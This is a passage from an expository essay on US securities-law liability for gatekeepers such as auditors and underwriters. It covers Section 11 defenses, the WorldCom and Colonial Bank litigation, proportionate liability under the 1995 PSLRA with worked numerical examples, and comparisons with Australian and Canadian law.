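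Tuch returned to the problem when he assessed a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels to require gatekeepers to report suspected wrongdoing to a regulator, which could combine information from different sources. Gatekeepers that reported would receive immunity from some lawsuits. Tuch supported the idea but pointed out that gatekeepers may not suspect anything until they pool their information or expertise. He proposed extending the plan to encourage collaboration among gatekeepers on the same deal.

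Giving an underwriter immunity for reporting a suspicion to the regulator may also lead it to rely on the regulator. Broad immunity gives the underwriter less reason to keep investigating after it reports. If the immunity is narrow, however, the report may increase the underwriter's exposure to liability, because it shows that the underwriter knew of a warning sign and needed to investigate further.

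### The two defenses in Section 11

Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act, the test for an underwriter or director depends on who vouched for the false statement. For ordinary parts of a registration statement, defendants can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true, which lawyers call the due diligence defense.

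The test is easier to meet for a part made on an expert's authority, such as accounts certified by an auditor. Other defendants need to prove only that they did not believe the statements were untrue and had no reasonable ground to believe so. They do not have to investigate first, but the expert must prove that it reasonably investigated its own part.

A federal judge, Cote (2004), explained in *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* that an audit opinion on annual accounts counts as an expert's statement if it appears in the registration statement with the auditor's consent. Auditors usually review quarterly accounts without fully auditing them, and send the underwriters a "comfort letter" describing the review. In 1979 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, assured auditors that these reviews would not expose them to Section 11 liability, and said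 that underwriters could not treat the reviews as expert statements.

| Part of the registration statement | What the underwriter must prove | What the auditor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the business | Reasonable investigation and belief | Nothing, because it did not certify this part |
| Audited annual accounts | No belief, and no reasonable ground to believe, that they were false | Reasonable investigation and belief |
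| Unaudited quarterly accounts | Reasonable investigation and belief | Nothing under Section 11 |

In each row, at least one of the two firms must investigate. The law excuses the underwriter from investigating the annual accounts because the auditor has that duty, but requires it to investigate the quarterly accounts, for which the auditor is not liable. Cote quotes Justice Lewis Powell's view that accountants who fail in their duties should be held responsible, not those who relied on them in good faith.

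Courts disagree about whether auditors are liable for false figures in the accounts they audit or only for their own opinions. The Ninth Circuit's *Hunt* decision held that an audit opinion does not guarantee the client's accounts. In March 2026, a federal court in New York held that PricewaterhouseCoopers could be liable for misstatements it had certified in Clarivate's registration statements. King & Spalding reports that in May the court refused to reconsider or to allow an early appeal, though it acknowledged that *Hunt* held otherwise. The disagreement affects the case for letting underwriters rely on auditors, because if an underwriter may trust audited accounts and the auditor is liable only for its opinion, neither gatekeeper might be liable to investors for a false figure.

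### Warning signs and WorldCom

The law can take a middle course between requiring gatekeepers to check everything and letting them rely on everything, by requiring a second check only when something looks wrong. Suppose a second check costs 6 and prevents harm of 4 on average, so checking every offering is wasteful. But one offering in ten shows a warning sign, and the check prevents harm of 31 in those offerings and only 1 in the rest. Checking only the suspicious offerings costs 0.6 and prevents harm of 3.1, averaged over all offerings.

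The WorldCom litigation tested when US law allows underwriters to rely on an auditor's work. WorldCom, a telecommunications company, announced in June 2002 that it would restate its accounts and filed for bankruptcy the following month. Its restatement for 2000 and 2001 included about $76 billion in adjustments and reduced its net equity from roughly $50 billion to minus $20 billion. Investors in its bond offerings of May 2000 and May 2001 sued the underwriters and the auditor, Arthur Andersen. Citigroup, whose investment bank had been a lead underwriter, settled for $2.575 billion. The remaining underwriters asked Judge Cote to rule before trial that they were entitled to rely on Andersen's audits and comfort letters.

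Cote accepted that underwriters may normally rely on audited accounts but held that their reliance "may not be blind". The investors pointed to WorldCom's line costs, its largest operating expense, which appeared significantly lower as a share of revenue than at its two closest competitors, AT&T and Sprint. For the 2001 offering, they also pointed to the decline of WorldCom's long-distance business. AT&T and Sprint had written down the value of their core networks in 2000, and WorldCom had not.

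The underwriters replied that the cost difference was public and that nobody else had taken it as evidence of fraud. They also argued that only clear and direct notice of an accounting problem should remove their protection. Cote rejected both arguments. The test was whether a prudent person who knew the industry would have doubted the figures, and a jury could decide that one would have. She refused to dismiss the claims, but she did not find that the underwriters had been careless.

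WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had borrowed heavily against his shares and faced serious losses if the price fell. The underwriters knew about this exposure, which gave him a motive to inflate the accounts. Cote ruled that it was not a warning sign by itself, because the investors had not shown that the underwriters had reason to distrust him.

A duty triggered by warning signs could reward gatekeepers for looking away. Section 11 limits this incentive by making liability depend on what a defendant had reasonable grounds to believe, as well as what it actually believed. The WorldCom underwriters did not dispute that they had to be familiar with the filings included in the offering documents, and Judge Cote held that they also had to apply their own expertise to those filings.

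For the quarterly accounts, the underwriters had to prove that they had investigated reasonably, whether or not there were warning signs. Cote called the comfort letters important evidence but insufficient alone. She rejected the underwriters' argument that WorldCom's managers had hidden the fraud too well for any investigation to find it, because without a reasonable investigation nobody can know what it would have uncovered. An underwriter that does investigate reasonably has a defense even if it finds nothing. This rule gives gatekeepers a reason to investigate, because they cannot skip a check and later escape liability by arguing that it would have failed.

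The underwriters also warned that they would have to hire their own accountants to repeat the auditor's work, which would raise the cost of capital. Cote answered that there are many options between collecting a comfort letter and auditing the company again. She cited *Software Toolworks*, an earlier case in which underwriters found a memorandum suggesting that a sales contract had been backdated. They demanded an explanation from the auditor, got written confirmation of particular contracts and asked other accounting firms about the accounting method. The Ninth Circuit found that investigation reasonable. An underwriter who is not satisfied with the answers can insist on disclosure, withdraw or accept the risk of liability.

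Lack of time is a more serious practical objection. Under a system called shelf registration, a large company can register securities in advance and sell them within hours of choosing an underwriter. Underwriters told the SEC that companies might prefer firms willing to investigate less. Some scholars cited in the opinion doubted that underwriters could still act as gatekeepers under these conditions, and one saw a strong practical case for requiring only enough inquiry to avoid recklessness. The SEC kept the standard and advised underwriters to study likely clients continuously, before any deal. That seems the better response to competition among underwriters, because a lower standard would reward the firms that check least.

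### Dividing responsibility for an audit

One auditor may also rely on another within the same audit. A multinational company may have a lead auditor that signs the opinion on the group's accounts and other firms that examine foreign subsidiaries. Under the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of US-listed companies, the lead auditor has two options.

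A group's lead auditor can take responsibility for another firm's work, in which case its opinion covers the whole group. It must then supervise that work, including by explaining the relevant risks, reviewing the planned procedures and examining some of the resulting documents.

Alternatively, the lead auditor can divide responsibility with the other firm under the standard AS 1206. The other firm then issues its own audit report on the subsidiary. The lead auditor must obtain written confirmation that the other firm is independent and properly licensed, and must ask whether it knows the relevant US rules. The lead auditor's report must name the other firm, state that the two have divided responsibility and disclose how much of the accounts the other firm audited. If the lead auditor cannot meet these conditions, it must do the necessary work on the other firm's part itself, qualify its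 opinion or decline to give one.

Dividing responsibility between audit firms works well when each firm checks a separate part of the company, because investors can see which firm examined which part. It also fits Section 11, which makes an accountant liable for the statements it certified. It works less well for risks that involve more than one part, such as a false transaction between the parent company and a subsidiary, unless the firms coordinate. French co-auditors, by contrast, sign one opinion and must review each other's work.

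An external auditor cannot divide responsibility with a client's internal auditors in this way. It may use their work to reduce its own testing, but it remains solely responsible for its opinion. The failure of Colonial Bank shows the risk of relying on internal audit work that was never done.

### Colonial Bank

Colonial, an Alabama bank, failed in August 2009 after its largest mortgage customer, Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, defrauded it with the help of two of the bank's employees. PwC was the bank's external auditor, and another accounting firm, Crowe Horwath, provided the bank's internal audit services. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) took over the bank's claims and sued both firms.

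The FDIC's *Complaint* (2012) focuses on the AOT facility, through which Colonial bought 99% interests in pools of mortgages that Taylor Bean was preparing to sell to investors. Taylor Bean was the only customer allowed to use it. The reported balance grew from $605.9 million at the end of 2006 to $1.55 billion a year later. The FDIC estimated that about 40% of the trades were fraudulent and had no collateral behind them.

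According to the FDIC, PwC decided to leave all walkthroughs of the facility to Crowe. A walkthrough follows a transaction from its start until it appears in the accounts, to see whether the bank's controls work. Crowe never did one and never identified or tested any controls specific to the facility. PwC reviewed Crowe's work, which contained no sign of such tests, but still concluded that the controls were effective and reduced its own testing.

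The FDIC alleged that Crowe left the facility out of its procedures even though its engagement letters covered controls there. It argued that if Crowe thought the work was outside its assignment, Crowe should have told the bank's management. The FDIC did not allege that Crowe was relying on PwC in return.

The two firms also allegedly made some of the same mistakes. Each accepted a report that gave the facility's total balance on a single line, without listing the mortgage pools that made it up. PwC's main test of the year-end balance was to ask Taylor Bean, the company committing the fraud, to confirm it. Crowe's 2006 papers showed $310 million of Taylor Bean loans in another facility that were more than 120 days old, although Colonial should normally have been repaid within 60 days. Crowe did not report this as a problem, and PwC had access to the papers.

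If these allegations are right, PwC could have discovered the gap just by establishing whether Crowe had done any work. That would have cost far less than repeating the work, which is a good reason to make such confirmation a condition of any reliance defense.

Crowe argued that it owed Colonial no professional duty because it only provided services and was not the bank's internal auditor. In September 2014, the judge rejected this distinction as "reed thin" (Aubin, 2014). PwC argued that Colonial's own negligence defeated the negligence claim against PwC, and the judge left that question for a jury.

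A different judge found PwC liable to the FDIC for professional negligence in December 2017. She rejected a parallel claim by Colonial's parent company because of the company's own responsibility for what happened, according to Accounting Today's *PwC ruled negligent in Colonial Bank auditing case*. Crowe settled with the FDIC for $60 million in April 2018. The court awarded damages against PwC that July, and the FDIC (2019) announced in March 2019 that PwC had settled for $335 million.

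Together the firms paid the FDIC $395 million. The agency had claimed in its complaint that more than $1 billion of the losses were avoidable, and it estimated that the bank's failure cost its insurance fund $2.958 billion in total. PwC paid about 85% of the combined settlements, but that figure is a poor measure of its share of the fault because the firms negotiated separately, and PwC did so after losing in court.

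## How the 1995 US Act divides a judgment

PwC and Crowe negotiated their Colonial settlements separately, so the amounts do not show how a court would have divided the blame between them. In securities fraud suits, courts divide it under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which Congress enacted in December 1995 over President Clinton's veto. The Act keeps joint and several liability for defendants who knew about the fraud. Most others pay only their own share, plus a limited extra amount if another defendant cannot pay.

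### Why Congress changed the rule

Most of these suits rely on Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which prohibits fraud in connection with buying or selling securities. Unlike Section 11, it covers everyday trading as well as new offerings. *Contribution and Proportionate Liability under the Federal Securities Laws* (Steinberg and Olive, 1997) explains that Section 10(b) contains no rule for sharing damages and that courts had inferred joint and several liability. Auditors, lawyers and underwriters often had insurance and only a marginal role in the alleged fraud. Many settled because they could not risk a judgment for the whole loss, even when they had a strong defense.

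A Senate committee complained that a defendant responsible for 1% of the harm could have to pay 100% of the damages. *The Fault Allocation Provisions of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act*, by St. Eve and Pilz, quotes the committee's report. In testimony included in the report, former SEC commissioner J. Carter Beese said that the old rule of joint and several liability had a legitimate purpose but encouraged plaintiffs to sue "as many deep-pocket defendants as possible".

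The House-Senate committee that settled the final text wrote of "coercive pressure for entirely innocent parties to settle meritless claims", according to *Apportionment of Liability Under the PSLRA* (Lobdell and Napolitan, 2012). The committee also believed that fear of unlimited liability kept capable people off company boards. Senator Pete Domenici, one of the bill's sponsors, cited studies showing that naming an accountant as a defendant added 30% to a case's settlement value.

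The 1% example is an extreme case. The Supreme Court had recognized a right of contribution in these suits in 1993, so a defendant with 1% of the responsibility ended up paying everything only if it could recover nothing from the others. That could happen when the company was bankrupt, but the alternative was to leave the company's share of the loss with the investors. Scholars also disagreed about whether settlements ignored the strength of the claims. Steinberg and Olive cite a 1991 study by Janet Alexander, who argued that they often did, and a 1995 article by Joel Seligman, who argued that the merits still mattered.

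### From verdict to payment

The detailed rules are in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. They do not change who is liable. A claim under Section 10(b) requires intent or, in most courts, at least recklessness, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care. An auditor that was only negligent therefore owes nothing under Section 10(b).

If a case reaches trial, the jury sets the total damages and answers three questions about each defendant. It answers the same questions about anyone else whom a party blames for the loss, including people who have already settled:

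- Did this person violate the securities laws?
- What percentage of the total fault does this person bear?
- Did this person commit the violation knowingly?

When setting the percentages, the jury must consider the nature of each person's conduct and how that conduct contributed to the loss. The Act gives no weights for these factors, and they can lead to very different shares for a gatekeeper. For example, an auditor that ignored obvious warnings behaved less badly than someone who invented revenue, but a proper audit might have prevented the entire loss.

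The court may not tell the jury how its answers will affect what anyone pays. A jury that knew the company was bankrupt might assign more fault to the auditor so that investors would recover more. Giving gatekeepers a larger share is one way to make proportionate liability deter carelessness, as the earlier example of the company with 80% of the fault showed, but an uninformed jury is less likely to do so deliberately.

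The liability rule depends on whether the jury finds that the defendant acted knowingly. A defendant that made a statement with actual knowledge that it was false is jointly and severally liable for all the damages. Recklessness does not count as knowledge, so a reckless defendant is liable only for its own percentage of the damages.

Suppose a jury awards investors $100 million. It finds the company 70% responsible, its auditor 20% and a second firm 10%, and it finds both firms reckless. The company is bankrupt and pays nothing. Investors have six months after the final judgment to ask the court to reallocate the company's share. Each reckless firm must then pay part of that share in proportion to its responsibility, but the extra payment cannot exceed 50% of the firm's own share. The auditor pays $20 million plus $10 million, and the second firm pays $10 million plus $5 million, leaving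 $55 million of the award unpaid.

| Final burden ($ million) | All can pay | Company bankrupt, 1995 Act | Company bankrupt, joint and several, investors pursue auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Auditor | 20 | 30 | 90 |
| Second firm | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Investors | 0 | 55 | 0 |

In this case, the cap produces the same result under two readings of the Act. Lobdell and Napolitan read the Act as holding the auditor responsible for 20% of the missing $70 million, or $14 million, which the cap reduces to $10 million. The Act might instead require the two firms to divide the whole $70 million between them, but the cap would still limit the auditor to $10 million and the other firm to $5 million.

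The readings differ when the missing share is smaller. If the bankrupt company were 30% responsible, the auditor 50% and the second firm 20%, the two firms would pay an extra $21 million on the first reading, leaving investors $9 million short, and the full $30 million on the second.

The Act treats some small investors better. An individual whose net worth is below $200,000, and whose damages exceed 10% of it, can collect the whole missing share from any of the reckless defendants. In the main example, someone with a net worth of $150,000 and damages of $20,000 would recover the full $20,000. Someone with the same net worth but damages of $12,000 would recover only 45%, or $5,400, because the loss was 8% of their net worth. Net worth includes the value of the investor's home, minus debts, so a homeowner worth $210,000 would not qualify even after losing half of that amount. The table assumes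 that no investor qualifies; if some did, the two firms would pay more.

A firm that pays extra may seek contribution from the party that failed to pay, any knowing violator, another reckless defendant that paid less than its proportionate share, or anyone else who was responsible and would have been liable for the same payment. It must bring the claim within six months of paying. When the company is bankrupt and nobody else is at fault, the firm may recover nothing.

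### What the new rule rewards

If the jury finds that the auditor knew the accounts were false, the auditor becomes liable for the whole $100 million. If it can pay, it bears $90 million after contribution from the second firm. The second firm still pays only $10 million, because reckless defendants must help cover a missing share only if investors cannot collect it from a knowing violator.

The auditor therefore pays three times as much if it knew about the fraud as if it was reckless. That reflects blame fairly, but it can encourage an auditor to avoid finding out. An auditor that suspects fraud and wants to keep the client risks $90 million if it investigates, confirms the fraud and signs anyway, but $30 million if it ignores its suspicions and signs. Under the old rule, it risked $90 million in either case. An auditor willing to refuse its signature still has good reason to investigate,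 because it can avoid liability altogether by not signing if it finds fraud. The Act weakens the incentive to investigate mainly for auditors that would hesitate to act on what they found.

In the same example, the Act also lowers the value of settlements. If the auditor did nothing wrong but has a 10% chance of losing at trial, its expected payment falls from $9 million under the old rule to $3 million under the Act. If the auditor was plainly reckless and has an 80% chance of losing, the expected payment falls from $72 million to $24 million.

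Both claims lose two-thirds of their value. Proportionate liability reduces the pressure on innocent firms, especially those that a $90 million judgment would destroy, but it gives guilty firms the same discount. Congress relied on other parts of the Act to filter out weak claims. One of them requires plaintiffs to state detailed facts supporting a strong inference of intent or recklessness before their case can proceed.

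### Public offerings

The Act left Section 11 of the 1933 Act largely unchanged. Auditors and underwriters sued under that section remain jointly and severally liable. But the new proportionate rule applies to outside directors, meaning board members who are not part of the company's management, unless they knew about the violation.

An auditor's liability therefore depends on the kind of claim as well as its conduct.

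| Auditor's conduct | Fraud claim under Section 10(b) | Claim under Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Nothing | Nothing |
| Negligent | Nothing | Joint and several |
| Reckless | Own share, plus up to half as much again for most investors | Joint and several |
| Knowing | Joint and several | Joint and several |

As a result, a negligent auditor may owe the whole loss from a public offering, while a reckless one may owe only a fraction of the loss from ordinary trading. This difference is hard to justify by blame alone. It is easier to justify as a way to encourage careful checking, because an offering cannot go ahead without the auditor's consent to use its opinion, and the auditor knows in advance which document investors will rely on. Congress was also aiming its reform at fraud suits, and Section 11 had its own defense for careful gatekeepers.

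Outside directors benefit considerably from the change. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Opinion and Order of Class Certification* (2006) quotes law professor Donald Langevoort, who expected it to remove nearly all liability for directors who had no part in the fraud, because their role in an offering is so small. A director with 2% of the responsibility for a $100 million loss would pay most investors at most $3 million, while an auditor with the same share could have to pay the whole loss under Section 11.

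### Whose fault counts

The shares must add up to 100%, so each defendant's share depends on whom else the jury may blame. Suppose the defendants in the main example also blame a law firm that helped design the company's transactions but that investors cannot sue. If the jury assigns the law firm 25% of the fault, the other shares shrink in proportion, to 52.5% for the company, 15% for the auditor and 7.5% for the second firm.

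| Final burden ($ million), company bankrupt | Law firm excluded | Law firm counted |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 30 | 22.5 |
| Second firm | 15 | 11.25 |
| Law firm | 0 | 0 |
| Investors | 55 | 66.25 |

The law firm pays nothing in either case. The Act also does not make the others cover its share, because the reallocation rule applies only to defendants' shares. Blaming the law firm saves the two audit firms $11.25 million at the investors' expense.

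Fraud cases often involve people whom investors cannot sue. In 1994, the Supreme Court held that investors cannot use Section 10(b) to sue those who only aided a fraud. In 2011, it held that only the person or firm with ultimate authority over a false statement counts as having made it. A lawyer who drafted much of a misleading document may therefore be at fault without being liable to investors.

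The Texas court faced this problem after the collapse of the energy company Enron. In the 2006 ruling that quoted Langevoort, Judge Melinda Harmon found no opinion from a court that had tried a case under the Act's apportionment rules. She worried that defendants would blame anyone they could think of, making the trial much longer. The people they blamed might not know about the accusation and would have no chance to defend their reputations.

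Harmon therefore required a defendant wishing to blame someone outside the case to identify that person before trial, set out the facts and show that the investors could have sued that person. At trial, the defendant had to prove that the person violated the securities laws. If it failed, the jury could not assign that person any fault. St. Eve and Pilz also conclude that only violators should receive a share. They argue that it would otherwise make no sense to ask the jury first whether each person violated the law.

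Lobdell and Napolitan disagree because the Act measures a defendant's percentage against the total fault of everyone who "caused or contributed to the loss", and that phrase is not limited to people who broke the securities laws. They also point out that an early draft had the jury assess the plaintiffs' fault too. Congress later removed the plaintiffs but did not require everyone else to be a violator. Lobdell and Napolitan argue that a court that leaves out other people's fault makes a defendant pay for harm it did not cause, which is the problem Congress was trying to solve.

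Lobdell and Napolitan also doubt that defendants would blame many outsiders. A defendant usually wants to convince the jury that there was no fraud, and explaining who else took part undermines that argument. A court could avoid the conflict by holding the trial in two stages, deciding first whether the defendant was liable and then how to divide the fault.

Their reading is closer to the Act's wording, but Harmon's gives gatekeepers a stronger reason to check. Under her reading, the fault of people from whom investors cannot recover does not reduce what the auditor owes. Under theirs, an auditor can owe less because a law firm was also at fault, even though the law firm pays nothing and the auditor's own failure did just as much harm.

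Courts have tended to take the narrower approach. Lobdell and Napolitan found at least three trials in which the verdict form appeared to limit jurors to assigning fault to violators. These trials are weak authority, however, because an appeals court overturned Harmon's order in 2007, for reasons unrelated to apportionment, and the trial courts that followed her approach did not publish their reasoning.

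Whichever reading a court adopts, proportionate liability gives co-defendants a reason to blame each other. Lobdell and Napolitan advise defendants to gather evidence of other parties' fault as well as their own innocence, and to consider whether they need separate lawyers. Such evidence may help a court determine which gatekeeper failed to do its work. But gatekeepers may also be less willing to share written doubts during a transaction, since another firm could later use them to shift the blame.

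### What juries have decided

Juries rarely apportion responsibility because so few cases reach a verdict. *A Tale of Two Trials* (Eth and Keats, 2022) cites figures showing that only 0.2% of federal securities fraud class actions from 1997 to 2020 reached one.

In November 2014, a jury found Derek Palaschuk, the former chief financial officer of the Chinese software company Longtop Financial Technologies, liable for all eight statements that the investors challenged. It assigned 50% of the responsibility to the former chief executive, 49% to the company and 1% to Palaschuk, according to The D&O Diary's *Securities Trial Jury Holds Former Longtop CFO Responsible for One Percent* (2014). The investors' lawyers at Kessler Topaz reported that the jury had found him reckless.

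The company and the chief executive never appeared in court, and the investors never collected any of their $882 million default judgment against them. Eth and Keats report that the investors' lawyers valued Palaschuk's 1% at about $6.3 million and eventually settled with him for $2.3 million. Even with the extra payment for uncollectible shares, he would have owed most investors no more than 1.5% of their damages.

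The Longtop verdict illustrates the "empty chair" problem that the New Zealand Law Commission described. The jury assigned 99% of the fault to two parties that were not there to defend themselves and did not pay. The court had dismissed the claims against Longtop's auditors before trial, and the jury divided the fault only among the three remaining defendants, so the verdict does not show what share an auditor would have received.

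In a much larger case, a court entered a $2.46 billion judgment against the consumer lender Household International and three former executives in October 2013. The company, its former chief executive and its former chief financial officer were jointly and severally liable for the whole amount, while the third executive, Gary Gilmer, was liable for 10%, or about $246 million. The D&O Diary also reported that Household's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had settled earlier and that the underwriters were no longer in the case.

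The full division of fault is less certain. The shares in an earlier report by The D&O Diary (55%, 20%, 20% and 10%) add up to 105%, so at least one is wrong. Gilmer's 10% matches the judgment. The judgment did not last, because an appeals court ordered a new trial on two issues in 2015 (Justia, *Glickenhaus & Co. v. Household Int'l, Inc*, 2015). The case ended in a $1.575 billion settlement, which received final approval in October 2016, according to the investors' law firm, Robbins Geller.

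Neither jury had to assign an outside gatekeeper a share of responsibility for a company's fraud, so an auditor negotiating a settlement has little evidence of the share it would receive at trial. The 1% and 10% figures are for executives, whose work and access to information differed from an auditor's. They are mainly evidence that juries may treat members of the same management team very differently.

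### Settling before the verdict

Because most cases settle, the rules for partial settlements may matter more than the jury's percentages. When one defendant settles, the Act protects it from contribution claims by everyone else. In return, the court reduces the judgment against the remaining defendants by the settling defendant's share of responsibility or by the amount it paid, whichever is greater.

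Suppose the auditor settles for $12 million, and a jury later sets the loss at $100 million and the auditor's share at 20%. A remaining defendant that knew about the fraud would owe $80 million, not the $88 million still unpaid. The investors would bear the $8 million difference because they settled for less than the auditor's share. If the auditor had paid $30 million, the remaining defendant would owe $70 million, and the investors would still recover $100 million in total.

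Before 1995, federal courts disagreed about how much to reduce a judgment against the remaining defendants when one defendant had settled. According to St. Eve and Pilz, the Second Circuit subtracted the amount of the settlement, while the Ninth Circuit subtracted the settling party's share of responsibility. The Ninth Circuit feared that under the Second Circuit's approach, plaintiffs could accept a low payment from one defendant, use the money to pursue the rest and still recover the full loss. The Act gives the remaining defendants the larger of the two reductions.

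One dispute in the Enron case was over what counts as a settlement. The lead plaintiff asked to drop its claims against the law firm Vinson & Elkins and several former Enron executives so that it could concentrate on the banks. The banks objected that the dismissals were really settlements, which would have reduced any judgment against the banks by the dismissed parties' shares.

Harmon rejected this argument in January 2007 in *In Re Enron Corporation Securities, Derivative & "ERISA" Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas). She found no evidence that the law firm or most of the executives had given anything in return, and held that plaintiffs could pursue the "deepest pockets". She held that the banks had objected too late in the case of Andrew Fastow, Enron's former finance chief, who had agreed to testify.

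The decision mattered most for any bank that a jury might find had acted knowingly, because that bank would have been jointly liable for the dismissed parties' fault without any reduction. A reckless bank could still have asked the jury to assign fault to the dismissed parties under Harmon's earlier ruling. The Act therefore did not stop plaintiffs from choosing defendants for their wealth, but it made doing so less profitable unless plaintiffs could prove that those defendants had acted knowingly.

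The effect of a partial settlement is also uncertain in public offerings. Law360's *Congress Must Resolve PSLRA Issue for Section 11 Litigants* argues that Congress should clarify which reduction applies to which Section 11 defendants, because the Act leaves the question to courts. An underwriter deciding whether to settle may not know how an outside director's settlement will affect the amount the underwriter owes.

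### How much pressure comes from joint liability itself

Kornhauser and Revesz also used their $100 claim against two equally responsible, solvent defendants to study settlement. If the plaintiff has a 50% chance of beating each defendant, the claim is worth $75 at trial under joint and several liability if the two outcomes are independent, and $50 otherwise.

Proportionate liability makes settlement straightforward. Each defendant expects to lose $25 at trial. If a trial would cost each defendant $5 and the victim $5 per defendant, any settlement between $20 and $30 with a defendant would leave both sides better off.

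Joint and several liability can instead discourage settlement when the outcomes are independent. Suppose trials cost nothing and the victim asks each defendant for $37.50, half the $75 it expects from a trial. If one accepts, the claim against the other falls to $62.50. The second defendant has a 50% chance of losing that amount, so it expects to pay $31.25 at trial and refuses to settle for $37.50. The victim does better by taking both to trial.

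If the victim will either win both cases or lose both, joint and several liability puts more pressure on defendants. The victim can settle with one defendant for $25. The other then faces a claim of $75 and a 50% chance of losing, so it will pay up to $37.50. The victim can collect up to $62.50 in total, $12.50 more than the claim is worth at trial.

These settlement results assume that each settlement reduces the remaining claim by the amount paid, as in the Second Circuit before 1995. The Act's reduction rule changes the last result even if both defendants remain jointly and severally liable. Once one defendant settles, the claim against the other falls to $50 or less, because the settling defendant's share is 50%. The remaining defendant expects to lose at most $25, so it will pay no more than that to settle. The victim can collect no more than $50 in total and does not get the extra $12.50.

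Some of the pressure Congress complained about therefore came from how some courts treated settlements, not from joint and several liability alone. Congress could have reduced that pressure by adopting the new reduction rule everywhere while keeping joint and several liability. Solvent gatekeepers would still have had to cover a bankrupt company's share, which was the larger problem for them and the larger benefit for investors.

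The old reduction rule could also produce settlements unrelated to blame. Kornhauser and Revesz show that when trials are expensive enough that everyone settles, a victim who can make take-it-or-leave-it offers can extract the same amount from each defendant, even if one is 25% at fault and the other 75%. This supports the complaint that gatekeepers with a small role paid too much.

### Is a share of the blame a share of the loss?

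The committee that settled the Act's final text objected to the "imposition of liability on one party for injury actually caused by another". On this view, an auditor with 20% of the responsibility for a $100 million loss caused $20 million of it, and making the auditor pay more is unfair even when investors cannot collect from the company.

*Drifting towards Proportionate Liability* (Kit Barker and Jenny Steele, 2015) criticized the move toward proportionate liability. The central objection to the "fair share" argument is that it confuses what a wrongdoer owes the victim with what wrongdoers owe each other. A wrongdoer whose conduct was a cause of the whole loss is responsible to the victim for all of it. The percentages describe how the wrongdoers should divide the damages among themselves, and do not mean that each caused only part of the harm.

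The objection is persuasive when a proper check would have stopped the fraud. Suppose an auditor recklessly approves false accounts and investors lose $100 million. In one case the chief executive exaggerated revenue under pressure from lenders, and in another he invented it to enrich himself. The auditor's conduct and the investors' loss are the same in both, but a jury might assign the auditor 40% of the responsibility in the first case and 10% in the second, because the chief executive behaved worse in the second. It would be strange to conclude that the auditor caused four times as much harm in the first case.

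The "fair share" argument is stronger when a gatekeeper's contribution was minor, or when it is unclear whether better work would have prevented the loss. Joint and several liability can also make the result depend on whom the victim sues, as the New Zealand Law Commission objected. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that joint and several liability divides the burden less fairly among defendants but is not necessarily less fair between defendants and victims.

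Investors also differ somewhat from the owner of a leaky house. The Senate committee wanted to protect investors in companies not accused of fraud, as well as the plaintiffs. Many investors hold shares in dozens of companies and may pay for gatekeepers' liability through higher audit and underwriting fees. For them, full compensation after one fraud is partly a transfer from their other investments. This is less true of a retiree who put most of her savings into a single company, which is a good reason for the Act's special treatment of small investors. However, the $200,000 limit excludes many people with modest homes and pensions.

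Australia has moved further toward proportionate liability. In *Hunt & Hunt Lawyers v Mitchell Morgan Nominees* (2013), two fraudsters had used forged documents to deceive a lender. The lender's law firm had drafted the mortgage so badly that it gave the lender no security once the forgery came to light. The High Court held, by three votes to two, that the fraudsters and the firm had caused the same loss, so the firm was liable for only 12.5% of it. The fraudsters were bankrupt, so the lender had to bear their shares.

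The law firm's job was to protect the lender, and a properly drafted mortgage would have let the lender recover its money despite the fraud. The more blame the court placed on the fraudsters, the less the firm had to pay for failing to do so. In the $100 million example, investors would lose $70 million under a rule without reallocation, compared with $55 million under the US Act.

Canada's federal corporate statute is closer to the US Act. Since 2001, it has applied proportionate liability to losses caused by errors in the financial information it requires companies to provide. Fraudulent or dishonest defendants remain liable for the whole loss. Other defendants must help cover a share that cannot be collected, up to 50% of the amount originally awarded against them. Small investors receive stronger protection. The same $100 million judgment would therefore cost the auditor $30 million and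 the second firm $15 million, as in the United States. Unlike Section 10(b), the Canadian rules also cover negligence claims, so they can limit what a merely careless auditor must pay.

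## What models and laboratory experiments predict for auditors

The US and Canadian reforms reduced what many auditors expect to pay after a fraud, which by itself gives them less reason to check. But managers may falsify accounts more often when they expect a weaker audit, investors may not sue for a small award, and audit fees and share prices will adjust. Economic models that include these responses make conflicting predictions. Ye (2023) reviews them in *The Theory of Auditing Economics* and reports that more liability raises audit effort, investment and total welfare under some conditions but not others.

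### A share that falls with effort

Most of these models assume that nobody outside the audit firm can see how hard it worked. *An Analysis of Auditor Liability Rules* (Narayanan 1994) is an early example. According to Feess and Nell, this group of papers compared joint and several with proportionate liability but took the client's behavior as given. In these models, the auditor chooses its effort, investors may suffer a loss, and a court decides what the auditor pays.

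In this kind of model, the auditor's incentive to put in more effort depends on how much that effort reduces its expected payment. A rule that lowers payments overall can still strengthen the incentive if it lowers them more for careful auditors.

Suppose 13% of the accounts an auditor receives are false. If the auditor misses a false set, investors lose 100 and the company is then bankrupt. A basic audit misses 70% of false accounts, while a careful audit misses 30% but costs 6 more. Courts cannot be certain how careful the auditor was, so even a careful one may have to pay.

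| What the auditor pays after missing false accounts | Expected payment, basic audit | Expected payment, careful audit | Saving from care |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | 9.1 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Half the loss | 4.55 | 1.95 | 2.6 |
| 80% after a basic audit, 20% after a careful one | 7.28 | 0.78 | 6.5 |

The auditor does the careful audit only under proportionate liability, even though it would pay more under joint and several liability. This advantage exists only if careful auditors sometimes lose in court. If a negligence rule always excused them, joint and several liability would already fully reward care.

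### When the client decides whether to lie

These numbers are based on a fixed share of false accounts. Hillegeist's 1999 model also includes the response of the company's owner, who knows the company's true condition and chooses what to report. The auditor then chooses how much effort to make and honestly reports what it finds. If investors lose money on false accounts, a court divides the damages.

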